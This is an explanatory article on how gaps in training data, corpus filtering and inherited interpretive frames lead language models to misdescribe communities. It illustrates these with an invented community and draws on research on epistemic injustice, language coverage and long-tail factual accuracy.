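# How gaps and inherited assumptions in AI training shape what models say about particular communities and histories

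## How a language model comes to describe a community

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about a community's customs, its origins, or what its members meant by their answers to a survey. The chatbots' answers depend heavily on the text the model learned from, and communities differ enormously in how much of that text they wrote themselves. Some have written a great deal, while others appear mainly in reports by officials, missionaries and visiting scholars, or hardly appear at all. Computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers study how this imbalance affects what models output about particular communities and their histories.

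An invented example shows the main ways training can shape what a model says about a community. A clinic in a market town serves the Tarrel, a made-up community of about 4,000 people whose grandparents left a river valley when the government built a dam there. A nurse at the clinic asks a chatbot which days the Tarrel fast, because fasting affects when diabetic patients should take insulin. She then asks for a one-page history of the Tarrel for new staff. Finally, she pastes in 200 written answers from Tarrel patients to the question "What makes it hard to come to the clinic?" and asks for a breakdown of the reasons.

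Suppose that the replies all arrive in seconds, in the same clear prose, and are all wrong. The fasting dates belong to a larger neighbouring people with the same religion. The history begins with the dam and describes the move as a resettlement programme, and half the page is about electricity. In the survey, the chatbot put 20 patients who wrote that "the house is heavy" under "low mood". Among the Tarrel, the phrase means that a household is in mourning and its members stay at home for forty days, as several of the patients explained in their next sentence.

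The model got the fasting dates wrong because of a data gap, meaning that knowledge about the community was missing, thin or second-hand in its training text. It got the survey wrong because of its interpretive frame, which is the set of categories, defaults and assumptions a model uses to decide what something means. The survey contained the evidence, but the model's frame had a category for depression and not for a household in mourning, so the model sorted the evidence into a category from elsewhere.

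The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Giving the chatbot the Tarrel calendar will probably correct its dates, but if it labels another 200 survey answers, it will probably mislabel another 20.

The history has both faults, and they are harder to separate. If nearly all the documents come from the dam company and the ministry, the model lacks the Tarrel's own account and has also learned to treat the history as a story about a dam. One rough test is to supply the missing account and ask again. If the new outline still opens with the dam and uses the elders' recollections as local colour, missing evidence was not the only problem. The test is rough because a supplied text can convey a way of interpreting the facts as well as the facts themselves. For example, a one-line note on what "heavy" means might well fix the problem with the survey too.

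### What the model learned and what it was given

Developers begin with a pretraining corpus, a very large, filtered collection of text, much of it from the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of the people who wrote that text never agreed to its use and do not know about it.

In pretraining, a program gives the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

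The exercise doesn't check whether a sentence is true, or whether its author had ever met the people in it. Suppose 100 passages about the valley reach the same point, and 80 continue with "resettlement" and 20 with "drowning", the Tarrel's own word for what happened. If nothing else in the passages separates them, a model that has learned the exercise perfectly gives "resettlement" a probability of 0.8. That is exactly right as a prediction, but it is no evidence of which word is better. If the chatbot always outputs the most likely word, it will never use "drowning" at that point, even though 20 per cent of the passages do. Chatbots often sample among the likely words, however, so the loss is seldom that complete.

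The knowledge a model retains from all this is stored in its parameters, without a record of who wrote what. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes a model's output as a blend of memorisation, which repeats patterns from the training text, and synthesis, which recombines them. The fasting dates look like synthesis. The training text had a few lines on the Tarrel's religion and many pages on the neighbours' calendar, and the model combined them into a fluent sentence that nobody had written.

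Pretraining alone produces a text predictor, which may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and then on ratings. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Raters' own backgrounds and standpoints affect the meaning they find in a text, an effect called positionality. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or client, rather than the raters, often determines which values the ratings should reflect.

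The problem is more basic for the Tarrel, because a rater who has never heard of them may see two sets of fasting dates, one stated confidently and the other hedged, and cannot tell which is right. The rater will therefore choose between them on some basis other than accuracy. Kay and colleagues make the broader point that cultural misunderstandings can get past both raters and developers' safety checks.

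The 200 survey answers were not used to train the model. The nurse put them in the prompt, the text that the model processes while it generates a reply, which left the model's parameters unchanged. The model could use the answers as a student uses notes in an open-book exam, instead of relying only on its training. Many chatbots can also search the web and use the pages they find in the same way, but this helps only if somebody has published something useful.

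However, a model still draws on its training when it processes supplied text. The survey file contains the words "the house is heavy", but the model's associations with "heavy" come from its training data, where the word is used more often for hearts than for houses. The model's output can therefore distort community data (interviews, survey answers, testimony or records from a particular group) even when the file is complete.

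### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

Any method of sorting 200 answers makes mistakes, human methods included. Whether the mistakes matter depends a good deal on their direction.

Suppose the clinic gives the same survey to 200 other townspeople, and that 40 people in each group actually describe low mood. The chatbot mislabels 20 answers in each group, so it is 90 per cent accurate for both. Among the townspeople, it misses 10 cases of low mood and wrongly adds 10, so it still counts 40. Among the Tarrel, it misses none and wrongly adds the 20 answers about heavy houses, so it counts 60. In the clinic's report, low mood is therefore 50 per cent more common among the Tarrel than in the rest of the town, a difference due entirely to the chatbot's errors.

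This error is systematic, meaning that it varies with who is being described, so it does not average out in a large sample. With 2,000 answers from each group and the same habits, the count would be about 400 for the townspeople, which is correct, and about 600 for the Tarrel. A bigger survey would only make the clinic more confident in a false difference. The overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is the same for both groups.

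Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 900 are correct, it is well calibrated. But suppose 950 of the questions were about the country at large and 50 were about the Tarrel, and the chatbot got 874 of the 950 right (92 per cent) but only 26 of the 50 (52 per cent). The total is still 900. So a model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be wrong almost half the time, at the same stated confidence, about the community the nurse is asking about.

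Poor calibration and ignorance are different faults. A chatbot that stated 50 per cent confidence in its Tarrel answers and got half of them right would be well calibrated. Its data gap would be just as large, but the nurse would know to phone somebody.

### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

Philosophers described similar failures among people long before chatbots existed. Much of the current vocabulary comes from Miranda Fricker, who uses "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone specifically as a knower. Black feminist scholars had explored related ideas earlier, as Kay and colleagues acknowledge, but most writers on AI have adopted Fricker's pair of concepts.

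*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) defines the term as a hearer giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, could not have inflicted the injuries he is accused of causing, but the white jurors still cannot bring themselves to believe him. Fricker calls such a case "systematic" because the same prejudice affects Robinson across his life, including in work, law and politics. This differs from the statistical sense of "systematic" used above.

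In hermeneutical injustice, a speaker is not understood because the concepts needed to make sense of her experience are not in common use. The standard case is Carmita Wood, a university employee whom a professor harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Goetze (2018) recounts in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* that Wood and other activists coined the term when they met to discuss such experiences.

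The Tarrel know what a heavy house is, which raises the question of whether they can suffer hermeneutical injustice at all. The philosophers José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson pressed this sort of objection, arguing that marginalised groups often have good concepts of their own, which Fricker's account seemed to leave out. Fricker replied that the common stock contains only what nearly everyone shares, so a concept can be missing from it and still be widely used within one community. Goetze builds on this by locating the harm in an experience that is unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person herself or to the people she needs to reach. What happened in the survey is close to the mildest version of hermeneutical injustice, which Fricker describes in Fricker and Law's *Think Interview*. In that version, someone understands her experience and can explain it to many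 others, but the particular people who need to grasp it lack the concepts.

Testimonial injustice fits the history better, because it concerns whose word counts. In an extreme form, which Fricker calls pre-emptive, nobody asks the speaker at all. *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which a court keeps using an old list of expert witnesses that no official has updated, so everyone who should have been added goes unheard. A pretraining corpus with no Tarrel authors works much like that list.

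A gap in the training data can also become an interpretive frame that the model later applies even to texts with no gap in them. Fricker calls a group hermeneutically marginalised when its social position keeps it from contributing enough to the shared stock of concepts. This happens almost literally in a training corpus, because a community that wrote few of the documents also supplied few of the categories the model learns.

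Prejudice is the first difficulty for the comparison with human listeners. Fricker does not count innocent error as testimonial injustice. Suppose an ethicist looks up a stranger, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and gives his views on ethics too little weight. He loses credibility, but on Fricker's account he suffers no testimonial injustice, even if the search was hopelessly careless. By that standard, mixing up two fasting calendars is only a mistake.

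Writers on AI often use the term "testimonial injustice" more freely than Fricker does. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies it to models that diminish marginalised voices because they learned from dominant groups' data. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) apply it to a system that processes Swahili less well than English, and so in effect treats Swahili speakers as less worth hearing. Poor processing without prejudice looks more like what Fricker calls innocent error. The term is easier to defend when the training data contains people's contempt for a group and the model reproduces it, which Kay and colleagues call amplified testimonial injustice.

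One way out is to accept, as *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025) argues, that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when no hearer is to blame. Another is to look for a hearer other than the AI system. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) grants AI systems a limited, artificial kind of agency without intentions or understanding, which is a weak basis for calling them prejudiced. The nurse, however, is a hearer in the full sense. If she trusts the chatbot's summary over what her patients wrote, she gives the chatbot credibility that she denies them. That credibility may also be undeserved. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only when a person accepts responsibility for them.

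Hermeneutical injustice applies more easily to language models because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Fricker calls it "purely structural", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* entry. Khanna and Li give the example of isiZulu training text with no words for dinosaurs or evolution, which would limit how much a model could help with a science lesson in that language, whatever anyone intended.

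A model's stock of concepts still differs from Fricker's common stock, which is the overlap between what different groups understand. A training corpus is closer to everything that anyone put into digital form, minus what the filters removed. A human listener who misunderstands "heavy" has usually never encountered the Tarrel meaning, whereas a model may have been trained on a few dozen documents that use it and still output the more common one. Mollema describes this with the philosopher Martin Miragoli's term "epistemic conformism", which means treating only the statistically dominant information as relevant, because it is dominant.

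A human listener can also ask questions. Fricker thinks that attentive listening reduces hermeneutical marginalisation a little each time, because it lets the speaker add to the shared stock of concepts. The chatbot with the survey file has no patient in front of it, and its parameters don't change as it works. If the nurse spots the mistake and explains about heavy houses, the correction lasts only while it stays in the prompt. She will have to paste it in again the next day, unless the chatbot has a memory feature that does it for her.

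## What training text contains and what filtering removes

Suppose a retired Tarrel teacher writes an account of the flooding of the valley and posts it on her nephew's small website. A model can learn from the account only if a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) finds it and the copy passes several automatic checks. These usually identify the page's language, look for banned words, score its quality and remove duplicates, though the order varies. Any of these checks can remove the page without a person having read it.

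AI companies seldom publish their training corpora, so researchers mostly study open ones. Many of these start with web pages archived since 2008 by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation.

### What the crawl reaches

Website owners can keep out Common Crawl's crawler with a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away. Partly because some do, popular sites make up less of the archive than their importance would suggest, according to notes Common Crawl posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

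Some kinds of site owners opt out of crawling more than others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tracks state media in FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl. It counts as state media any news outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including both the BBC and Russia's RT, and separates editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Part of the rise came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The share rose most sharply after mid-2024, by which time many publishers had blocked crawlers. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold in that period, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less.

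Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, but the 2022 ratings give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. This large rise occurred within a small part of the corpus, as state media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025.

The imbalance between languages is much bigger. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares languages' shares of pages in a March 2026 crawl with their estimated numbers of speakers. The last column below shows each language's share of pages divided by its number of speakers, scaled so that English is 1.

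| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 2.4 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 1.7 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 1 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.17 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
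| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of Common Crawl, although Tamil has more than 100 times as many speakers. Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, makes up only about 0.2 per cent of the crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of web pages in Indian languages. The datasets that developers share with one another are even more lopsided. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only material makes up 57.4 per cent of dataset volume on Hugging Face. Arabic makes up 0.2 per cent, though its speakers are 4.1 per cent of the world's total.

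A language's share of the corpus is a poor guide to how much its speakers have written. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. A lot of writing by Filipinos may therefore be in the corpus but labeled as English. They also warn that the page-counting software probably misses some text in non-Latin scripts.

A language's share of Common Crawl may also differ from its share of the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that English makes up only 20 per cent of the web, Chinese 19 per cent and Hindi 3.8 per cent. Some of these figures rest on estimates, and the methods differ, so subtracting one set from the other would not give a reliable measure of what the crawl misses. But the estimate for Hindi is 19 times its share of Common Crawl. If it is even roughly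 right, much of the Hindi on the web is missing from the crawl before anyone applies a filter.

Khanna and Li extended the comparison to all 7,613 languages in a standard catalogue. They scored each language on its strength offline (its number of first-language speakers and whether parents pass it on) and on its presence online. About 27 per cent were above the median offline and below it online. They call these languages "Invisible Giants" and argue that their concentration in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous Americas follows colonial history. The name fits Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and little digital content, but it probably doesn't fit most of the others, because a language can be above the offline median with far fewer than a million speakers.

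### Identifying the language

Once the crawler has saved the teacher's page, a program labels its language. If she wrote in Tarrel, the label will almost certainly be wrong, because these programs can only identify languages their developers included. The one Common Crawl uses can identify 160 languages.

These programs also make many mistakes with languages they do cover. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 80 volunteers, mainly language-technology researchers, to label web text in 109 languages, and then tested eight widely used programs on it. They scored each program from 0 to 100 using F1, which falls when a program misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to that language. GlotLID, the program with the widest coverage, averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 93.0 on Bible verses, but only 68.6 on the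 web text. Most of the others did no better, even though each average counted only the languages that the program covered.

The Bible verses help explain the drop. For most languages that rarely appear in training text, developers have little except religious writing to train a language identifier on. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID is biased towards religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. A small language's section of a corpus may therefore keep translated scripture but lose everyday text such as football gossip. Missionaries translated much of that scripture, so this affects whose words remain in the corpus as well as which topics.

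The test probably overstates how well language identifiers work. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers to label, since nobody could search the web at random for a rare language. Pages that every identifier had missed never reached the volunteers, and some volunteers had hardly anything to label.

### Banned words

If the teacher wrote in English, her page is much more likely to reach this stage of filtering, but it may still contain a word on a blocklist.

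Google built C4, a widely used open corpus, from Common Crawl, deleting every page that contained any term from a list of obscene and offensive words. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined the effect on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use. It has its own grammatical rules, such as the "be" in "he be driving", which marks a habit. They identified text in this variety with a classifier that other researchers had developed using tweets, and compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist.

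| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 166,428 (37%) |
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 30 million (8%) |

The corpus lost nearly five times as many flagged documents as the roughly 34,000 it would have lost if they had disappeared at the same rate as everything else. Omission of "is", as in "he running", was also much rarer in the surviving text, although it had been the most common of the grammatical features before the blocklist was applied.

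However, the classifier is far from reliable, and it did worst on the texts it rated most likely to be African American Language. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to look for features of the language in 1,054 texts. They found such features in 44.7 per cent of the texts that the classifier had rated 50 to 60 per cent likely to be African American Language, but in only 23.0 per cent of those it had rated 90 per cent or more. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

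The 37 per cent figure is therefore the loss among documents that the classifier flagged. It applies to real African American Language only if the blocklist removed correctly and incorrectly flagged documents at similar rates, and it may not have. Lists of rap search terms, for example, could easily contain more obscenities than ordinary conversation. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

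Deas and colleagues also ran the classifier on 12 open corpora. It flagged between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents, and 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, a baseline collection restricted to educational pages. The true shares are probably lower, unless the classifier also misses a lot. Deas and colleagues compare these figures with the African American share of the US population, which is roughly one in eight. The comparison is loose, since many African Americans write mostly mainstream English online and the corpora include text from around the world, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of this size.

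### Scoring quality

Newer pipelines rely less on word lists and more on statistical filters. In one common design, developers train a classifier to distinguish documents they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages, then score the whole crawl and discard the low-scoring pages. In another, they train a small language model on the good documents and discard text that the model predicts poorly. Ziems and colleagues warn that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked by Reddit users tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

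These "quality" scores are an imperfect measure of how good a document is. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that such filters help mainly because they remove the worst text. The text that remains need not resemble the good documents, and the scores can depend on irrelevant features such as length. They may therefore favour the ministry's page about the dam, which is long and reads like an encyclopaedia article, over the teacher's page, which is short, full of Tarrel place names and written in a very different style.

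Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. They ran each filter on two equal-sized samples of web documents, which their classifier associated with African American Language and white Americans' English respectively, with at least 80 per cent probability. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores to the African American Language sample. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which complicates the idea that Wikipedia-based filters are the main cause of this disparity.

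The 80 per cent threshold weakens this result. In C4, the human judges had found African American Language in fewer than a third of the texts rated that highly. If the texts in the filter test were similar, some of the 13 filters may just have been removing lists of search terms, as they were designed to do.

A second test avoided the problem by using sources of known origin: transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. That is mildly encouraging, because the transcripts are the closest of the three to everyday speech, but the test didn't compare any of the sources with mainstream English. Transcripts like these are scarce on the web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters do, which seems right, because a filter can't keep conversations that were never posted.

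### Removing duplicates

Much of the web is copied, so developers delete repeated documents. FineWeb's developers did this within each crawl but not across crawls. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state-media articles in the corpus, but removing copies across all the crawls would have left 58 million.

A page that stays online for ten years can therefore enter the corpus many times. The ministry will presumably maintain its website that long, but the teacher's nephew may stop after two years. Stricter deduplication would reduce this advantage, and would also remove repeated copies if 40 newspapers had reprinted the ministry's press release, but it would not help a page that the crawler never found. The audits by Li and colleagues and Deas and colleagues did not measure whose writing deduplication removes, so any claim about whose writing it favors overall is a guess.

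### What the finished corpus covers

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, to a region of the world using only its web address. An address ending in ".mw", for example, suggests Malawi. They could identify a region for only 25.61 per cent of the documents.

Even those labels are weak evidence about authors, since someone in London can write about Malawi on a Malawian website. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared a sample of their most reliable labels with the region specified in each page's code, where there was one, and 41 per cent matched.

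They then sorted the material into 19 world regions and 14 cultural topics, such as values, knowledge and social relations, which gives 266 combinations. Every combination had at least 50 documents, their threshold for saying that evidence exists, but some regions had over 100 times as much material as others. The survey found no benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, for 56 of the combinations (21 per cent), including 11 of the 14 topics for the Caribbean. The surveyed benchmarks therefore can't show how well a model handles those subjects.

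Fifty documents is a low threshold in a collection of 30.9 billion. The topic labels are also rough. They matched the agreed judgement of two human annotators only 22 per cent of the time, and the annotators often disagreed with each other. Al Ghussin and colleagues reran the analysis with labels scrambled at that error rate, and the coverage result held in every run. We can therefore be fairly confident that some text exists for every region, but less confident about its topics.

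An earlier version of the analysis shows how much coverage depends on English. It used only a sample of the English documents, and the entire Caribbean appeared to have no coverage. When Al Ghussin and colleagues added the remaining English documents, the amount of English text from such regions grew about fiftyfold and the gaps disappeared. The amount of text in the regions' other main languages did not change.

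When Al Ghussin and colleagues repeated the count for pairs of a language and a country, 7.7 per cent of the combinations of pair and topic had neither enough documents nor a benchmark. British English had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi, where it is the most widely spoken language, had 546. For about a third of the pairs, more than half the documents came from a single website, so what a model learns about a country in a given language can depend heavily on one publisher.

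### Text about a community and text by its members

None of these counts separates what a community wrote from what others wrote about it. A search of the corpus for "Tarrel" might return 300 documents, 290 of them from the ministry, the dam company, a missionary society and a doctoral student. The community would look well documented, and a model could learn a good deal about it from text that never mentions a heavy house.

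Text that contains features of African American Language may not come from its native speakers. Judges in a study by Deas and colleagues read C4 texts with these features and concluded that native speakers probably hadn't written 51 per cent of them. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others came from companies' social media accounts that were imitating the style to sell something. About 12 per cent of the documents that the classifier flagged overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. African American artists often do write these lyrics, but they are a poor guide to everyday speech.

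Text in a community's own language may not give that community's own account either. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and that 58.5 per cent of those came from outlets under government control. A model trained on such pages may learn a government's account of events along with Uyghur vocabulary. Public funding alone doesn't mean that a text comes from outside the community, however. State media also supplied 6.8 per cent of the Māori pages, all from editorially independent broadcasters whose staff may well include Māori journalists.

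Researchers have better records of who created the smaller datasets they build to train and test language software. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) compared the countries these datasets represent with the countries where their creators worked. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to judge, most datasets about the country came from institutions elsewhere. An institution's location doesn't reveal a researcher's nationality, and these datasets are not pretraining text. But they include many of the tests that show developers where a model is weak, so people working outside a country often choose the test questions about it.

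### Knowledge that never reached the web

Crawlers cannot collect knowledge that nobody has put online. *What AI doesn't know* (Dennison, 2025), an essay first published in Aeon as *Holes in the web*, illustrates this with a family disagreement. Dennison's father had a tumour that looked malignant, and hospital doctors recommended surgery. Both parents opposed it, but Dennison sided with the doctors after searching the internet for days. The father then quietly avoided the operation. One patient's case cannot show whether a treatment works, and the search results may have been entirely right. But they could draw only on what people had put online, and Dennison argues that huge areas of human knowledge are not there.

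Dennison cites *Language Extinction Triggers the Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge* (2021), a study by the biologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte. They counted 12,495 medicinal uses of particular plants in records they gathered from North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75 per cent of these uses were known in only one language, and most of those languages were under threat.

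The study examines languages rather than internet text, so it can't show how much of this knowledge a corpus lacks. It doesn't test whether the remedies work. The count also depends on where botanists interviewed people, since a use known in three villages looks unique if a researcher visited only one. All 12,495 uses came from researchers' notes or publications, so the count also leaves out any use that nobody wrote down.

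Oral knowledge is difficult to collect, even with good intentions and recording equipment. A knowledge tradition is a community's established way of gathering, testing and passing on what it knows, and in an oral tradition the testing may happen while the story is being told. If a Tarrel elder gets the order of the flooded villages wrong, her cousins correct her. A transcript of one evening records her words but may leave out the corrections and the shared understanding of who has the right to tell the story.

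Written records can be out of reach too. Suppose the ministry scanned its engineering reports years ago, while the families' handwritten petitions against the dam are still in boxes at the district court. Both are primary sources, but only the reports can reach a training corpus. Even if the petitions were scanned, they might still be left out, because only a small percentage of Common Crawl is in formats other than ordinary web pages.

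Communities also withhold some knowledge on purpose. In 1940, Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia told the anthropologist Charles Mountford in confidence about sacred sites and ceremonies. When Mountford's book describing these came out in 1976, members of the Pitjantjatjara Council went to court because women, children and uninitiated men in their own community were not supposed to see the material. They won an order stopping the book's sale in the Northern Territory.

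In a case like this, the community wants the gap in the corpus, and adding data would harm it further. The case also shows that withholding can fail when someone else publishes the material, and the only version available for training may then be the one its owners tried to suppress. A corpus audit cannot tell whether material is missing because a community kept it secret or because it was overlooked.

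### Machine-written text returns to the corpus

People write a shrinking share of new text unaided. For a small language, even a modest amount of machine output can far exceed what its speakers have written. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 language-country pairs in which every document came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" that publishes machine-translated pages in bulk.

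Wikipedia has the same problem on a smaller scale. Volunteers who want to help a small language can run English articles through a translation program and post results that they often can't read. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic edition, increasingly with machine translation. Its administrator asked to close it, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations.

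Those percentages are the volunteers' estimates, not the results of an audit. For some small languages, Wikipedia is among the largest sources of text online, so developers train translation software on it. If that software then writes the next batch of articles, the next model is trained on its mistakes as if they were correct usage. Speakers could break the cycle by correcting the articles, but the smallest languages have the fewest speakers with time to do it.

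Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) uses a computer simulation to explore a related loop, in which the public can lose knowledge through people's choices about how to learn. Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. At each step, simulated people can learn in the traditional way, which draws from the whole distribution, use AI, which is cheaper but draws only from the middle, or skip learning. What they learn becomes public knowledge, and they use what earlier learners found to judge whether the tails are worth the extra cost.

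In the main version, making AI 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. As fewer people sampled the tails, others had less reason to think anything valuable was there. The collapse was milder when people quickly updated their estimates of the tails' value.

The simulation shows that such a spiral can happen even when each person makes a sensible choice, but not that one is happening. Peterson assumed that AI output leaves out the tails and that rare knowledge is worth having, and he chose the size of the discount. Real chatbots sometimes produce unusual information, and they may lead some readers to sources they would never have found otherwise. The figure of 2.3 depends on the simulation's settings, and nobody has measured the equivalent values for actual readers.

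## How scarce text produces confident errors

Suppose the retired teacher's page got through every filter and gives the dates when the Tarrel fast. A model trained on the page may still output the wrong dates, because a few sentences barely change its parameters.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on the long tail, the many subjects that each appear only rarely in the training text. According to the review, rare facts adjust a model's parameters only weakly and erratically, and later text on common subjects often overwrites those adjustments.

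### Why the guess comes from a neighbour

Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 sentences stating that the neighbouring people fast in spring, and 10 stating that the Tarrel fast in autumn. A model could learn both facts. It could also ignore the name and give "spring" a probability of 0.99 and "autumn" 0.01, whichever people the sentence is about.

The training penalty for each word is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In base 2, ignoring the name gives a penalty of 0.014 on each sentence about the neighbours and 6.7 on each sentence about the Tarrel, an average of 0.08 over the 1,010 sentences. If each people had 505 sentences, the average would be 1. The pressure to learn which people fasts when is therefore about 12 times weaker in the lopsided corpus, although the fact itself is no harder.

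A nurse who asked this model about the Tarrel would almost always get "spring". Badhe and colleagues point out that chatbots often discard the least probable words before choosing one, so she might never get "autumn".

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses shoes to illustrate a shortcut that models can learn. If a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to put "red" after "shoes are" for either brand. It then relies less on the conditional probability (the answer for this brand) and more on the marginal one (the usual answer to this kind of question). Real models seldom ignore a name completely, so this example is an extreme case.

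If the corpus contained nothing about Tarrel fasting, the model's best prediction would be "spring", since the neighbours share the religion. It would produce that guess by the same process it uses to recall a fact, and in the same fluent prose.

A model can also have the correct answer stored but give a more common one instead. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions about subjects of varying popularity. It answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly, but a list of its most probable answers included the right one 37 per cent of the time. Some of those additional correct answers must be luck, since certain questions have few plausible answers.

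Liu and colleagues then trained three models further on correct facts, with and without a step that lowered the probability of popular wrong answers. The step improved accuracy in all six comparisons (three models, two sets of questions), as one would expect if popular answers were crowding out correct ones.

### Measuring the effect of frequency

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), the standard early study by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

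Recent experiments show more directly that frequency causes some of these errors. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models and repeatedly tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models mostly picked whichever country had appeared more often in the training text. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, this tendency weakened and the models learned to compare areas sooner. However, they did this by selecting different text, so changes of topic may explain part of the effect.

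Chan and colleagues found the same early habit in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the largest model's first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the test. These included eight of the nine versions in which the model had to pick the smaller item, where the more famous name is usually wrong. The largest models later learned many of the comparisons properly. In the small models, where the researchers tracked the habit to the end of training, it faded but did not disappear.

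For a more capable model, the best evidence comes from RiDiC, a dataset of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, to write about each one. A smaller model split every reply into about 25 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Popularity is based on views of the subject's English Wikipedia page in 2024.

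| GPT-5's factual precision in English | Well known | In between | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, checked against the subject's own page | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Rivers, with other Wikipedia pages added | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Disasters, own page | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Disasters, other pages added | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Cars, own page | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cars, other pages added | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

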